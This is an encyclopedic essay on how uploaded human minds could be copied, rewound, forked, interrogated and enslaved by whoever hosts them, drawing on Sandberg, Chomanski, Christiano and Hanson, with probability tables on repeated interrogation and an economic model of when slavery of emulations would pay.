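# Vulnerability of uploaded minds to coercion, theft and torture

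## What an uploaded mind is and why being data exposes it

An uploaded mind, or emulation, is a computer program that reproduces how one person's brain works closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one, but there is a research programme for it called whole brain emulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) laid out in *Whole brain emulation* after a 2007 workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They counted copying among the technology's attractions because copyable brains could have a very large economic effect and a person with a backup might outlive their body.

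Because an emulation could be copied, it would also be vulnerable. Anyone who wants something from a living brain has to deal with its owner, since the brain sits in one skull. An emulation would be a file, and whoever controlled the hardware that stored or ran it (the host) could treat it like any other file. How worrying this is depends on what an emulation would have to contain, how soon one could exist, and what control of the hardware would allow.

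### From a brain to a running program

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) gives the standard description of how a mind is uploaded. Researchers scan a particular brain's structure in detail, then build a software model faithful to its physiology that, when run, has essentially the same internal causal structure as the brain.

An emulation differs from an imitation because it reproduces the brain's causal structure. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might copy the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up something plausible. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The report calls the diary model a simulation because it matches outputs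 without reproducing the process behind them.

The work begins with preservation, because scanning at the needed resolution destroys the brain. The American company Nectome uses chemical fixatives to lock the tissue in place and then stores it cold. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* reports that a 2015 paper in the journal *Cryobiology* showed that this method kept the neural structure of rabbit and pig brains in fine detail, and that the Brain Preservation Foundation recognised the team in 2018 for preserving a large mammal's brain. The treated brain can never work again, but the hope is that its structure holds enough information for a later reconstruction.

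Technicians then scan the fixed brain by cutting it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photographing each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses (the contact points between them). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

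A map of a brain's connections can't be run as a model until somebody adds rules for how each cell behaves. Philip Shiu and colleagues did this for the fruit fly in 2024 with a simple rule. Each model neuron accumulates input, leaks some of it away, fires when it reaches a threshold, and resets. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, the map supplied only the wiring and the number of contacts. Everything else was either predicted by another model or set to the same value for every neuron. When Shiu's group stimulated the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity travelled to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Tests on living flies supported some of the model's predictions and contradicted others.

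Recordings of a living brain at work would help fill in the missing values, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat them as one of the basic ingredients of an emulation. A brain stored after death can't supply any recordings, so whoever emulated it would have to infer function from structure alone, which Zanichelli and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

The last step is to run the model, which needs something to turn light, sound and hormones into signals for the model neurons and to turn their output back into speech and movement. A thief would want this model and could leave behind the raw scan images, which are far larger. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes, so a whole mouse brain would take one to two terabytes. If the same figure held for the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain, a human emulation would take one to three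 petabytes, around a millionth of the size of the raw images. This is a crude estimate, and a faithful model might need far more.

### What the idea assumes

Sandberg acknowledges that uploading depends on several assumptions. The philosophical ones are that the mind is a physical process, and that a state is a pain or a memory because of its role in a network of causes and effects, whatever material it occurs in (functionalism). The others are empirical. There must be a level of detail below which the brain's workings stop mattering, instruments must be able to detect everything above that level, and computers must be able to handle it. Sandberg regards the research programme as a way to test these assumptions.

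Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) repeats Tyler Bancroft's argument that we should take seriously the possibility of consciousness in a computed brain. Neuroscientists generally hold that the brain produces consciousness. Brain cells obey physical laws, mathematics can describe them to any precision, and computers can solve the equations. The weakest step is the inference from computing a brain to producing consciousness. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, and a simulated brain might likewise feel nothing. Defenders of emulation answer that a mind, unlike a storm, is a matter of organisation, which is the functionalist assumption again.

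Eric Mandelbaum, whom Chomanski cites, points out that neurons constantly convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. He argues that if consciousness arises from these conversions, and the specific neural hardware is essential to it, then a model that treats each neuron as a unit with inputs and outputs leaves out the part that matters. An emulation would have to model processes below the level of the neuron to have any chance of producing experience. Chomanski doesn't settle the dispute. He assumes only that the chances of success are high enough to make the ethics worth working out.

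Mandelbaum's objection doesn't remove every danger, though. If he is right, and a future emulation behaves exactly like its original while feeling nothing, then torturing it hurts no one. But a thief could still get the original's passwords and secrets from it, or make it do the original's job, because both uses depend only on its behaviour. No accepted test would show whether an emulation feels anything, so a host, a victim's family and a court might all have to act without knowing.

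Scientists are also unsure how much detail an emulation needs to reproduce even the brain's behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues list several features whose importance is still poorly understood: glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical junctions between neurons, particular proteins, and the chemicals that alter the state of whole circuits.

### The state of the field at the end of 2026

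Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. Researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* about ten times. In 2024 a consortium finished mapping the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A map of the male followed on 3 September 2026, when Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented it for Google in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. It covers over 166,000 neurons, and Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as the first finished map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Press counts of its connections differ widely, from about 125 million in IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* to 300 million in The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million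 connections in fruit fly brain*.

According to the New Indian Express, complete wiring maps exist for only two adult flies, so nobody can yet say how much healthy brains of the same species differ. This matters for uploading because an emulation of a particular person has to capture what makes that person's brain different from others. Flies are an easy case, because their wiring varies little and learning shapes it less than it shapes a mammal's cortex.

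Brain mapping is far less advanced in mammals. The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole, and projects now under way aim at 2 to 3%. The largest human map is also about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked the reconstructions of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Cost is one reason. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from about $16,500 for the first worm. At $100 each, reconstructing a human brain's neurons would cost more than $8 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace than a fish larva's. Recording brain activity is even further behind. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate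 that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

The San Francisco startup Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating beside a flickering image of a brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years.

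Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published days later, is much more modest. The team had joined Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activated sensory neurons, the brain model ran, and a few of its output neurons steered the body. The system largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and the team had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand. The body could already walk. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

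As a control experiment, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a fly's virtual body and trained the pair until it walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Since a worm's wiring can make a virtual fly walk, lifelike walking is very weak evidence that anyone has uploaded a fly. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and the first author of the brain model, conceded to The Transmitter that the company's result was not a full copy. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, prefers to speak of levels of uploading. Preserving Hope replies that any model with some anatomical wiring would then count as a partial upload, which would make the word "upload" meaningless. Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and criteria of success.

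Work on humans is at the planning stage. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) describes a project to train a model on brain data that scientists plan to gather over the next five years, and notes open questions about its usefulness and feasibility.

### What a host could do

The male fly's map did, however, show on a small scale what can happen to a nervous system once it is a file. Its makers released it under an open licence, and within days strangers had connected simulations of it to video games. One developer, Alex Wormuth, linked it to the shooter *Doom* and used two dopamine-releasing cells as the signal for damage in the game, to see whether the network would learn from it. Someone online worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answered that nobody had uploaded a fly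 and that these simulated brains were not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He is very probably right about the fly. But the publishers had no control over what other people connected the map to, and the same would apply to a human upload, whether it was released under a licence or leaked without one.

The table lists ten powers that come from holding a mind as data and compares each with the closest thing anyone can do to a person with a body.

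| Power | What the host could do | Nearest limit for a person with a body |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Inspect the state of every modelled neuron at any moment | Interrogators have speech and behaviour; scanners that work on living people don't resolve single neurons |
| Copy | Duplicate the file and leave the original as it was | Nobody can duplicate a living person |
| Start | Run a scan at any date, including long after the original's death | Doctors can resuscitate only soon after the heart stops |
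| Stop | Halt the mind in mid-thought and hold it there for years | Under anaesthesia the body goes on living and ageing |
| Delete | Erase a mind in an instant, with no remains | A killer leaves a body and a missing person |
| Rewind | Restore an earlier saved state, so that the mind loses everything since | Sedatives can block new memories for some hours; they don't restore an earlier self |
| Fork | Start several instances from one saved state and treat each differently | A captor has one prisoner and one attempt at a time |
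| Edit | Change the values that underlie a memory, mood or motive | Drugs, surgery and indoctrination are slow and blunt |
| Change speed | Run the mind faster or slower than the calendar | Isolation distorts a prisoner's sense of time, but a day in a cell takes a day |
| Control all input | Supply every sight, sound and bodily feeling | A prisoner in the dark still feels hunger and a heartbeat |

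Sandberg described most of these powers years ago. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he noted that people could start an emulation multiple times, stop it, delete it and restore it from a backup, and that this confuses many ethical systems. Death is bad partly because it permanently ends a person's experience. An emulation could suffer what he called a partial death, in which somebody destroys it and then restores it without the memories formed since its last backup. The restored mind would not notice the loss. If a host saved an emulation on Monday, questioned it on Tuesday and then restored Monday's state, the mind would believe it was still Monday.

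Rewinding an upload erases part of its life, while forking it creates several lives from one. The instances are identical at the split, with the same memories, loyalties and reasons to think they are the original. Their experiences then diverge, and a host could use what it learned from one instance on another that doesn't know the first exists.

An emulation could live through more or less time than passes on the calendar, depending on how fast its hardware runs it. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would experience about two years and nine months in one calendar day. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobby project that simulates the male fly's wiring. Its builder measured 0.23 times real time on an ordinary processor and 1.46 times on a graphics card, so changing the chip alone made the simulation about six times faster. High speed is a less immediate concern for mammals,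 since Zanichelli and colleagues find that even real-time simulation with simplified neurons strains memory and the links between chips. A very fast human emulation would depend on future hardware, and a slow one is just as possible. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has asked whether emulations should have a right to live in real time so that they could keep up with everybody else.

Copying, stopping, deleting and rewinding an emulation are much easier than reading or editing it, because the host only has to handle files and doesn't need to understand the mind. Neuroscientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for decades and still can't fully predict its behavior. A host with a perfect record of every neuron might be unable to find a particular memory in it, and a careless edit would probably damage the mind long before making it obedient. For a long time, the quickest way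 to learn what an emulation knew might be to run it and ask.

### How vulnerable, and to whom

Sandberg wrote in 2014 that anybody with access to the system could erase or alter an emulation's software and mental states. The emulation's body would not be self-contained, and its survival would depend on hardware it might not control. It could also suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". These violations have no real counterpart among crimes against living people, because the victims or their families generally find out.

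Chomanski assesses how vulnerable this makes an emulation using a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. Person B is vulnerable to person A when B lacks something B needs to flourish, B can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. Chomanski calls it "extreme vulnerability" when all three conditions are fully met, but each can also be met to a degree. B is less vulnerable when more independent people can supply the thing, when it matters less, or when rules limit A's freedom to withhold it.

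A woman whose emulation runs on a server rented from one company, with no copy anywhere else, would be an extreme case in Chomanski's sense. Everything is at stake for her, because she needs processor time to think at all. Only this company can provide it, because only this company has her current state. The company can also switch the machine off, over an unpaid bill or after a change of owner.

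Suppose she places a backup with a second, independent company. If the first company shuts her down, the second can start her again, so she is safer by Chomanski's measure. But the second company can also copy her, run her or edit her. She needs only one willing supplier of processor time, but her privacy depends on every holder of the file behaving well, so each new holder adds another chance of failure. Under the graded definition, the backup therefore makes her less vulnerable in her need for processor time and more vulnerable in her need for privacy. A person planning an upload would have to trade the risk of deletion against the risk of theft.

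Moving to a new host doesn't solve this either, because the company could transfer her latest state and secretly keep a copy, and nothing in her experience would reveal it. Stricter contract terms would limit what the company could do if somebody enforced them. Chomanski doubts that regulators would be more reliable than hosts, so he would let emulations buy protection from competing agencies. Sandberg suggested encryption and legal ownership of the hardware as protections.

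Adults often make themselves vulnerable to friends, spouses and airline pilots, but Chomanski argues that these cases differ from an emulation's. People rarely need their friends to stay alive, and passengers choose to board, whereas an emulation has no say before it exists. He thinks very small children are a better comparison, except that an emulation might be dependent for its whole existence and would have an adult's mind throughout. The point about consent is weaker for someone who arranged her own upload. But she agreed to a particular host and terms, and an instance that a thief starts ten years later would remember agreeing to something quite different.

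Chomanski argues that whether it is wrong to put anyone in this position depends on what the people in control can be expected to do. He imagines a child with an indestructible implant that lets one man alter the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. The implant would be harmless among people who always act justly and monstrous among sadists. Real people fall somewhere between, and the evidence about how they would treat an emulation is all indirect, since none of it comes from observing a host with an uploaded person in its power. Philosophical arguments can show which abuses the technology would permit, and economic and game-theoretic models can show when a self-interested host would gain from them. Animal experiments give some indication of how far memories and motives can be edited. Records of real break-ins and results in cryptography bear on the security of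 the file itself. Legal texts show what the law already forbids, and surveys show what people fear.

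## Arguments about interrogation by rewinding and copying

An interrogator who held an emulation could save its state before the first question and return to that state whenever the questioning went badly. Paul Christiano's *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), an essay on protecting emulations with cryptography, describes an attacker who saves a snapshot of a person and exposes it to "a billion different inputs" until one produces the desired response. Caution offers limited protection, because a person who is on guard almost every time only has to slip once, and the attacker can build on the slip. Christiano considers an emulation whose code the host can neither read nor alter. The host can still carry out the attack by starting the program and talking to it, unless rollback protection prevents the restarts.

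An interrogator who can restore an emulation to a saved state can use what he learns in one session to prepare the next. Suppose a thief has the emulation of a bank's security chief. He starts it from the saved state and poses as a police officer, but she asks for a lawyer and says nothing else. He restores the state, and this time a lawyer walks in. She distrusts the lawyer but mentions her deputy by name, so in the third session she gets a call that seems to come from the deputy. By the fortieth session the thief knows her jokes, her grudges and the phrases that make her suspicious, while she remembers none of the earlier sessions. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom Chomanski quotes, wrote that the manager of a simulated world could change the past by returning to a save point. In an interrogation, this changes the past only for the prisoner, because the interrogator keeps his memories.

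Forking lets the thief make these attempts in parallel. He starts 500 instances, tries a different approach on each, and keeps whatever worked. He can't learn from one session before starting the next, but he gets all the results at once.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the chance that one session succeeds. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A prisoner who gives in one time in a hundred would seem very tough to anyone who questioned her once, but over 500 sessions the chance that she gives in at least once is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%.

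| Chance of success in one session | Sessions needed for a 99% chance overall | Calendar time for one-hour sessions in a row, at 1,000 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 44 | under 3 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 28 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 4.6 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 1.9 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4.6 million | about 6 months |

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could go through 500 one-hour interrogation sessions in 30 minutes. No human could conduct them, because the prisoner would wait almost 17 subjective minutes for every second the interrogator spent thinking. The interrogator would have to be a script, an AI system or another emulation running just as fast.

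A thief without fast hardware could run more copies on slower hardware. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, over a range of at least a million times slower to a million times faster than a human. If he is right, 500 instances at normal speed would cost about as much as one instance at 500 times normal speed, and either option would finish the 500 sessions in an hour. The thief would have more reason to use the single fast instance if he expected to learn things in earlier sessions that would help him in later ones.

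An interrogator gains far more from saving partway through a session than from starting over each time. Suppose the security chief will talk only after five things go right (she believes the lawyer is real, she believes the line is private, and so on), and each has a one in ten chance. An uninterrupted session succeeds one time in 100,000. If the interrogator saves the state after each success and retries only the step that failed, he needs about ten attempts per step, or fifty in all. Christiano has something like this in mind when he writes of finding one unguarded moment and escalating from it.

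### Whether the attempts are independent

Unless an emulation's software adds random noise, two runs that start from the same state and receive the same input will produce the same output. An interrogator therefore has to vary something between sessions to get a different response, though a different opening sentence or a longer pause may be enough.

The bigger problem for the formula is that all the sessions involve the same woman with the same reasons for keeping quiet. One first interview in a hundred could succeed in two very different populations of prisoners. In one, every prisoner has a 1% chance of giving in at each session, so 500 sessions would break 99% of them. In the other, 5% of prisoners have a 20% chance of giving in at each session, and the rest never give in to anything the interrogator knows how to try, so 500 sessions would break only 5%. An interrogator who had questioned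 each prisoner once couldn't tell which population he was dealing with.

No existing research can tell him either, because nobody has ever been able to question the same person for the first time twice. The best evidence on real interrogations comes from the psychologists Laurence and Emily Alison. According to Schneier on Security's *The Science of Interrogation* (2017), police gave them more than 1,000 hours of taped interviews with terrorism suspects, which was more than any researcher had obtained before. The Alisons could compare many suspects and many interviewers. They couldn't observe how a suspect who stayed silent would have responded to a different first question. (An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through as many hours of questioning in a single calendar hour.)

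An interrogator with more than one saved state would have a better chance of success, because he could vary the prisoner's state as well as the questions. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, or 192 copies in a sixteen-hour waking day and about 70,000 in a year. Anyone who stole the archive could run the emulation from a night when she was drunk, the week after a funeral, or a moment when she already knew the secret but hadn't yet been warned to protect it. The archive is meant to insure against loss, but saving more often also makes it more useful to a thief.

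### Secrets that can be checked and secrets that can't

The formula counts a session as a success when the prisoner tells the truth, but the interrogator also has to recognise the truth. He can easily check a password by trying it, and if it fails, he rewinds the prisoner. A lie delays him by only an hour, or by a few seconds if the prisoner is run at high speed. Some systems lock an account after several wrong guesses, but there is no such limit on an encrypted file that he has already copied.

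He may not need to ask for the password. Since the host supplies everything she sees, he could show her an ordinary morning at her own desk and let her type it into a copy of her usual login screen. For a secret like that, p might be close to 1 in the first session.

Interrogators may have no way to check answers about plans, motives or the names of accomplices, and human interrogators have gone badly wrong with such answers. In 2014 the US Senate's intelligence committee reported, from the CIA's own records, that seven of the 39 prisoners known to have undergone the agency's "enhanced" interrogation techniques had produced no intelligence in its custody, and that several prisoners had made things up. The CIA disputed the committee's conclusion that the programme hadn't worked. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whom the CIA sent to Egypt for questioning, said that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to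 use chemical and biological weapons. Colin Powell repeated the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Al-Libi later withdrew it, saying he had invented it to stop the mistreatment.

The Alisons concluded that rapport gets more useful information out of suspects than harshness does. This doesn't make an emulation much safer, because an interrogator who can rewind her could practise building rapport. The security chief might find herself talking to a stranger who seems to understand her unusually well because he has already met her 199 times, none of which she remembers. The finding does suggest that a thief who only wanted information would have little reason to hurt her, though a cruel or impatient one still could.

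Comparing the answers of two instances of one person is a much weaker test for lies than comparing the answers of two suspects. If suspects who have had no chance to talk to each other agree about details they had no reason to rehearse, they probably both saw the same thing. Two instances can agree without coordinating because they think alike and share a memory. They will agree about anything in that memory, including honest mistakes and any cover story the person learned before the state was saved.

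Comparing the instances' answers can expose details invented after the split. Suppose the interrogator asks each of 500 instances an unexpected question, such as who sat nearest the door at the meeting. If the meeting happened and she remembers it well, nearly all of them will give the same name. If she is making the meeting up, small differences in how each conversation went will probably lead different instances to different names. But people also fill gaps in real memories by guessing, and those guesses would vary too. So the level of agreement suggests whether she had the answer in mind before the split, but it doesn't show whether the answer is true.

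Repeating an interrogation also produces false confessions. Suppose a guilty prisoner has a 5% chance of confessing in any session, and an innocent one has a 0.1% chance, because she is frightened or wants it to be over. A confession in a single session is strong evidence of guilt, because a guilty prisoner is fifty times as likely to confess. After 500 independent sessions, a guilty prisoner has almost certainly confessed at least once, but 39% of innocent prisoners have too, which makes a confession only weak evidence. After 5,000 sessions, a confession is almost no evidence, because 99% of innocent prisoners have confessed.

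An interrogator who honestly counted every session would still learn a lot, because he would expect 25 confessions in 500 sessions from a guilty prisoner and usually none or one from an innocent prisoner. But he could also delete the sessions without a confession and keep a recording of a calm woman confessing within an hour of her first interview. The prisoner couldn't contradict it, since one instance really did confess and the others remember nothing. A court would need a trustworthy record of how many times the host had started her.

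### Archived copies as witnesses

Hanson describes similar techniques as ordinary tools of law. He assumes that most emulations are used to being copied and often create "spurs", copies that do a short task and then end or retire. He thinks most emulations would regard a spur's end as something they had chosen not to remember rather than as a death.

*Rules*, the law chapter of Hanson's book, suggests that courts could use copies archived just before a key event to infer what a person knew and intended at the time. If the security chief left a door unlocked on Thursday afternoon, a court could run her copy from noon that day and ask about her plans for the door. The copy would have no memory of the crime, so hindsight could not change her account. However, she would know that a court had woken her and could probably guess which of her plans had gone wrong. She would also care what happened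 to the defendant, who is either herself or the person most like her in the world. She might therefore lie, and the court could not check her answer.

Hanson also suggests that emulations could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity, and *Rules* predicts that even shallow reading would help courts detect pain, intent and lies. This is speculative because it assumes that one person's brain areas correspond closely enough to another's for the same activity to mean the same thing, which nobody can yet confirm. The method might work best between two instances of the same person, but such an examiner might not be impartial in a trial.

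The chapter also proposes using copies to test officials for bias. A judge's spurs, all started from the same state, could each hear the same case with a single detail changed, such as the defendant's sex. Different verdicts would be much better evidence of bias than a court can get from a living judge, who can hear a case for the first time only once.

Some of the proposals are meant to protect privacy. An isolated police spur could search someone's private records as thoroughly as it liked, report only whether it had found a violation, and then end. In what Hanson calls a "safe", two people who disagree can each contribute a spur. For example, if a minister can't reveal why she wants a bridge closed, her spur can explain everything to a critic's spur inside a sealed environment. The critic's spur sends out only a yes or no, which the critic can believe because it comes from a copy of himself,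 and neither spur ever leaves.

The seal works only if the number of questions is limited. A random password of eight keyboard characters has about 6.6 × 10^15 possible values, and 53 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. A police force with access to someone's saved mind could learn the password by sending in 53 spurs, each of which reports one harmless-looking bit. The protection therefore depends on whoever counts the runs, as with confessions.

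### Consent and the right to silence

Hanson's emulations mostly agree to these arrangements. The most detailed terms for someone who hadn't agreed come from a work of fiction, *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (LoadBear, 2015), which imagines an uploaded man who lets anyone download and run him on published conditions. The user must not torture him and must give him uncensored contact with at least one outside body from a list. Rolling him back requires his prior consent, which he must give while mentally competent, so consent obtained by getting him drunk doesn't count.

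A host who can rewind could get around the consent rule by asking for consent repeatedly. If the man agrees to a rollback one time in a hundred, the host can ask 500 times and keep a recording in which he says yes. Erasing each refusal would break the terms, since it is itself a rollback without consent, but he wouldn't remember refusing. The outside contact matters because someone beyond the host's control could notice that the same man had called to introduce himself 500 times. That contact has to be with the real outside body, not the host imitating it.

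No court has had to decide whether a copy of a person counts as that person under the right not to incriminate oneself. If the Thursday-noon copy is legally a different person from the defendant, it is an ordinary witness, and courts can usually compel witnesses to testify. The right to silence would then give defendants little protection, since the state could always wake a copy and question it instead. If the copy is legally the defendant, it can refuse to answer, and Hanson's archive can be used as evidence only if the accused agrees to open it.

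Investigators could also read the copy without asking it anything. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination covers compelled testimony but not a compelled blood sample. The stored state of a single neuron seems comparable to a blood sample, but what a large group of neurons reveals about her intentions seems much like testimony, so someone would have to decide where to draw the line.

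### What the prisoner could do

An interrogator gains nothing by rewinding a prisoner who would stay silent whatever anyone said or showed her. She could commit to silence before she was scanned, so that every instance woke up already committed. LoadBear also proposes making the commitment public, on the theory that people won't bother to start a mind that they know will refuse to cooperate. That should work better on an employer than on an interrogator, who can easily test whether the commitment holds.

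An upload resolved to resist interrogation would have to be extremely reliable. For an even chance of getting through 500 independent sessions, her chance of slipping in each has to be below about one in 720. For Christiano's billion inputs it has to be below about one in 1.4 billion, and nobody keeps a resolution that well. She also has to recognise an interrogation, which is hard if it looks like a call from her sister. Emulations in Hanson's forecast would have some practice, because they agree to occasional tests in simulations they can't tell from reality. They come to suspect a test whenever something unusual happens, though they then have to live with that suspicion.

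Software could help an uploaded person resist interrogation more reliably than willpower. Christiano's design lets the person pause herself for as long as she wants. It also has her consider restricting what she can do, for instance by giving up the ability to inspect her own code so that nobody can talk her into handing it over. But each instance started from a saved state would still have to realise that something was wrong before it paused.

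She might also arrange not to know the secret. Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012), proposed a version of this for living people whom an attacker might force to reveal a key. Their participants played a computer game that taught them a secret sequence without their becoming aware of it. They couldn't tell anyone the sequence, but they could later prove who they were by playing the trained parts better than the rest. This fails for an emulation because the thief has a copy of her that can play the game and log in, so he doesn't need her to state the password.

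Keeping the secret out of her brain would work better. Several people could each hold part of a key that works only when they combine the parts. She could also have a spur learn the secret, do the job that requires it and then end, so that the version of her that continues never knows it. These methods suit secrets she can plan around, such as a password she can change after her scan, but they can't protect what she already remembers about her friends.

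Even a perfect arrangement of this kind protects the secret but may not protect her. An interrogator who thinks she knows will keep asking, and his reasons for stopping depend on whether he believes the attempts are independent. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she knows. If he is sure that anyone who knew would give in on 1% of attempts, then after 500 failures he should put the chance that she knows at under 1% and give up. If he thinks instead that nineteen people in twenty never give in, 500 failures should only lower his estimate from 50% to 49%, and he has almost as much reason to continue as when he began.

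## Economic models of mind theft and forced labor

A thief who steals an emulation for a secret has little use for her once he has it, but one who wants her labor can keep her working for as long as customers pay, and with enough hardware he can run thousands of instances at once. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared this to software piracy and warned that an upload who lost a single copy might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves in various hidden corners". But in *The Age of Em* (2016), his study of a whole economy of emulations, he saw no good reason to expect that most would be slaves, mainly because slavery would earn so little. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, thinks most would be slaves.

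### How copying lowers wages

In a 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't much care whether more people like her exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she accepts if the copy could earn enough for a life she considers worth living. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their wages, and the copying stops when wages reach the lowest she would accept on a copy's behalf. Most lawyers might refuse to be copied, but a few willing ones could fill the whole trade, provided there are enough of them to prevent collusion on wages.

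In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson split the resulting wage into three parts: the cost of the hardware the worker runs on, her share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the job. Her share of the training cost shrinks as more copies divide it. If it cost 10 million to train the lawyer and a million copies work in the trade, each copy has to earn back only 10.

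Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once there are scans of about 1,000 people competing for jobs and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. He calls such workers poor, but they wouldn't suffer hunger, dirt or illness, because a comfortable virtual house costs little compared with running the mind that lives in it.

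Spurs, the short-lived copies that Hanson also wants to use as witnesses and auditors, would do most of the work. An emulation who works eight hours a day and rests for sixteen needs 24 hours of hardware a day. A copy who starts rested, works eight hours and then ends needs only eight, so each hour of her work costs a third as much. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon whose employer saves her state one morning after she has slept well. When she tires after several operations, he deletes her and starts the rested surgeon again, but this means she never learns from the operations.

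Hanson thinks emulations would accept this, because those who didn't mind would take the jobs. He expects them to be less casual about theft. Some would let anybody copy and run them, but most would fear that theft could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. He predicts that theft would provoke great moral outrage.

### When slavery would pay

Slavery is profitable when keeping a worker costs less than hiring a free one. Suppose hardware costs 1.00 an hour, and holding an emulation against her will costs another 0.15 for monitoring her, sealing off her network and hiding the operation. Her owner then spends 1.15 on each hour of work. If free emulations do the same work for 1.10, hiring one would save him 0.05 an hour. If they charge 4.00, he gains 2.85 an hour by keeping her, about two and a half times his costs.

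| Free wage per hour | Owner's gain per hour | Drop in output that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | −0.05 | He loses money even if she works as well as a free worker |
| 1.15 | 0 | None |
| 2.00 | 0.85 | 43% |
| 4.00 | 2.85 | 71% |

This is why Hanson writes that low wages "remove most profits from slave ownership". But a wage of 4.00 is the top of his range, so the conclusion depends on where in that range a job falls and on what the worker spends the difference on. If she spends it on hardware for sleep and leisure, an owner could try to keep that money by working her without rest, as owners of human slaves often did. But in Hanson's economy, free spurs already sell their labor without charging for rest, so the owner would be competing with people who had given up their leisure voluntarily.

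In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar made a similar argument about farming. Where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, a free worker can farm for himself, so a landlord has to pay him nearly everything he produces. The landlord profits only if the state stops the worker from leaving. As the population grows, wages fall towards subsistence, and owning a worker becomes little cheaper than hiring one.

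History had seemed to contradict Domar's link between scarce labor and coercion, since serfdom faded in western Europe after the Black Death made workers scarce. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) reports a better test, which used records from more than 11,000 Bohemian villages in 1757 to control for other influences. Serfdom was harsher where there was more land per worker. This supports Domar, although serfs, unlike uploaded minds, could not be copied.

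By the same reasoning, raising emulations' pay to protect them could make enslaving them more profitable. Hanson told io9 that the further a minimum wage rose above the market wage, the more eagerly businesses would evade it with hidden copies. In the example, a law that raised the wage from 1.10 to 4.00 would make slavery very profitable instead of loss-making. A limit on copying would have a similar effect, because it would keep labor scarce. Both policies may still be justified, but they would need much stronger enforcement than would be needed in a market where slaves were worth nothing.

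### What theft does to the value of training

The table compares a slave with a free worker whose skills are common. A thief profits more from a mind with rare skills because he doesn't pay for the training. Hanson expected families of copies to sell trained labor for well above the cost of running it, as software companies do, to recover what they spent on training.

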